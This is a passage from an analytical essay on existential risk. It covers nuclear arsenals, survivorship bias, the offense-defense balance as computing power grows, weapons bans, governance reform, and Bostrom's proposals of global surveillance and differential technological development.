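Judging the risk from a world that survived also introduces a bias. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 5% yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone, about 16 would get through 81 years. People in all 16 would look back on a history without such a war, and they would do so however high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. It should matter less for nuclear war than for a disaster that leaves no survivors, because most nuclear wars would leave someone to remember them.

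Schmachtenberger sees a related bias in stories of progress. On The Great Simplification, he points out that the winners of wars write the history, and exterminated peoples and extinct species can't object to it.

### Fewer warheads, for now

Nuclear arsenals have shrunk, which counts against the idea that an arms race can only escalate. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It had 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of 83%, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons.

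The decline in the world's stock of nuclear warheads may be nearly over. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects new warheads to be added faster than old ones are dismantled soon. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number available for use at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

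The number of warheads also doesn't measure the hazard very well. A world with 12,000 warheads could still destroy itself, and a war could begin as easily as it could with more. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Both countries then took steps to avoid escalation, which could be seen as a success for deterrence or as another near miss.

### Do exponential trends last?

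Exponential trends usually level off. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, had the force of about 50 million tons. Over those 16 years the record doubled about every 17 months. At that pace it would have grown another thousandfold by 1975, but nobody has tested a larger bomb since. Such bombs were too heavy to be of much use, and more accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads.

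However, a trend can level off too late to prevent a catastrophe. By 1961, bombs were already big enough to cause one. A hazard that levels off at 1% a year still leaves the world in the first row of the table. Another technology may also continue the trend after the first one levels off. For example, a limit on the size of bombs does not limit engineered diseases.

### Can defence keep up?

More powerful technology doesn't always favour the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a conflict. Suppose a piece of software has 100 unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, which on average number

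A × (100 − D)/100

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

In one model, better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. As the tools improve further, the defender eventually finds nearly all of them and the attacker has few left to use. A model of ground invasions follows the same pattern. Small armies leave gaps in a front, and an attacker can mass its troops at one of them. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can fill the whole line.

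If AI follows this pattern in hacking, the hazard will rise for a while and then fall. But in the model, no new flaws appear, so in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. They would also have to get repairs to users quickly, since attackers can learn from the repairs, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence works this way. The United States is planning a missile shield, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. A shield that stopped 90% of 1,000 warheads would still let 100 through.

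### Weapons that countries gave up

Countries have sometimes abandoned whole classes of weapons, as with the treaties on germ weapons and medium-range missiles. Chemical weapons are probably the most complete case. A convention banning them came into force in 1997, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles its members had declared.

These bans don't always hold. International investigators found that Syria used the nerve gas sarin in 2017, more than three years after joining the convention, and the missile treaty collapsed in 2019. Gas also had limited value against troops with masks and protective suits, and a weapon that could decide a war would be much harder to give up.

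### Could better government be enough?

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt argues that reformed liberal democracy might manage the danger, though he warns that this may not be his own view. He would break the link between money and politics, by constitutional amendment if necessary. The government would then rely on about a dozen powerful taxes instead of many detailed rules. The taxes would include a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises by $10 a year to $200, and a 200% tax on advertising.

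Schmachtenberger thinks this can't work even in principle. Apart from the competition between countries, he argues that money is stronger than law. The companies that a law would hurt most have the best reason to fund its opponents, and they can threaten to move abroad. Politicians who depend on campaign funding would have to approve any reform of it.

He goes too far in calling it impossible. One of his own examples of harmful progress is leaded petrol, but governments banned it one after another, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Every country eventually did. Governments managed this without a world government, even though the companies involved were rich.

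But both successes depended on affordable substitutes, and taking part did not make any country easier to conquer. A government that fears a rival's AI has no equally good substitute for building its own. Rutt's taxes would therefore probably work better against pollution than against an arms race.

### The proposed ways out

Schmachtenberger wants to replace rivalry with "anti-rivalrous" arrangements, in which one person's gain also benefits others. Private property would give way to shared access. He thinks that if vehicles were shared, about a twentieth as many as today could meet everyone's transport needs, and that people would gain status from what they create instead of what they own.

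A small group would build such a society first. Since nobody in it would profit from lying or hiding information, he expects it to solve problems better than its neighbours. It would export the solutions, so other countries would depend on it and have less reason to attack. They could copy the social system, but copying it would change their own incentives, so they could not use it as a weapon.

Rutt likes the idea but has never seen a convincing way to achieve it, and an earlier project of his failed for that reason. Schmachtenberger admits that nobody has yet specified the new system properly, and says that warlike cultures slaughtered the more peaceful ones in the past. A rival might copy the new society's inventions without adopting its customs.

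Changing people's motives would also do little to reduce the danger from weapons that are easy to make. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut that danger by only 5 or 10%, because even a few such people are too many if the weapon is destructive enough.

Strong global governance would deal with the conflict between states, because a world authority could ban a dangerous weapon and inspect everyone. If individuals could make the weapon, Bostrom says, states would also need extremely effective policing. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring the feeds for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

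Bostrom doesn't say whether such a system would be worth having. It could help a dictator stay in power forever, and a world government would have no outside rivals to show that another way was better. If a world government had a 1% chance each year of falling into the hands of a tyrant, it would have only a 37% chance of avoiding this for a century. But building a surveillance system or negotiating a treaty takes time, so a government that waits until the black ball appears may act too late.

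The most modest proposal is to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for example, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, instead of manufacturers selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone.

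A single government or laboratory can start doing this without anyone else's agreement. Rivalry can even help, because a rival that copies a vaccine or a way of fixing software makes the world safer. However, many technologies are useful for both attack and defence, and rivals will disagree about which ones count as defensive.

A small shift towards defence could leave states worse off if offence starts with a very large advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate one, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and any war between them is large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. That is hard to believe of nuclear or biological weapons,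 since a short war could be the worst of all.

Favouring defence mostly gains time. Bostrom warns that it can't solve the problem by itself if destruction remains easier than protection for some technologies, however far both advance.
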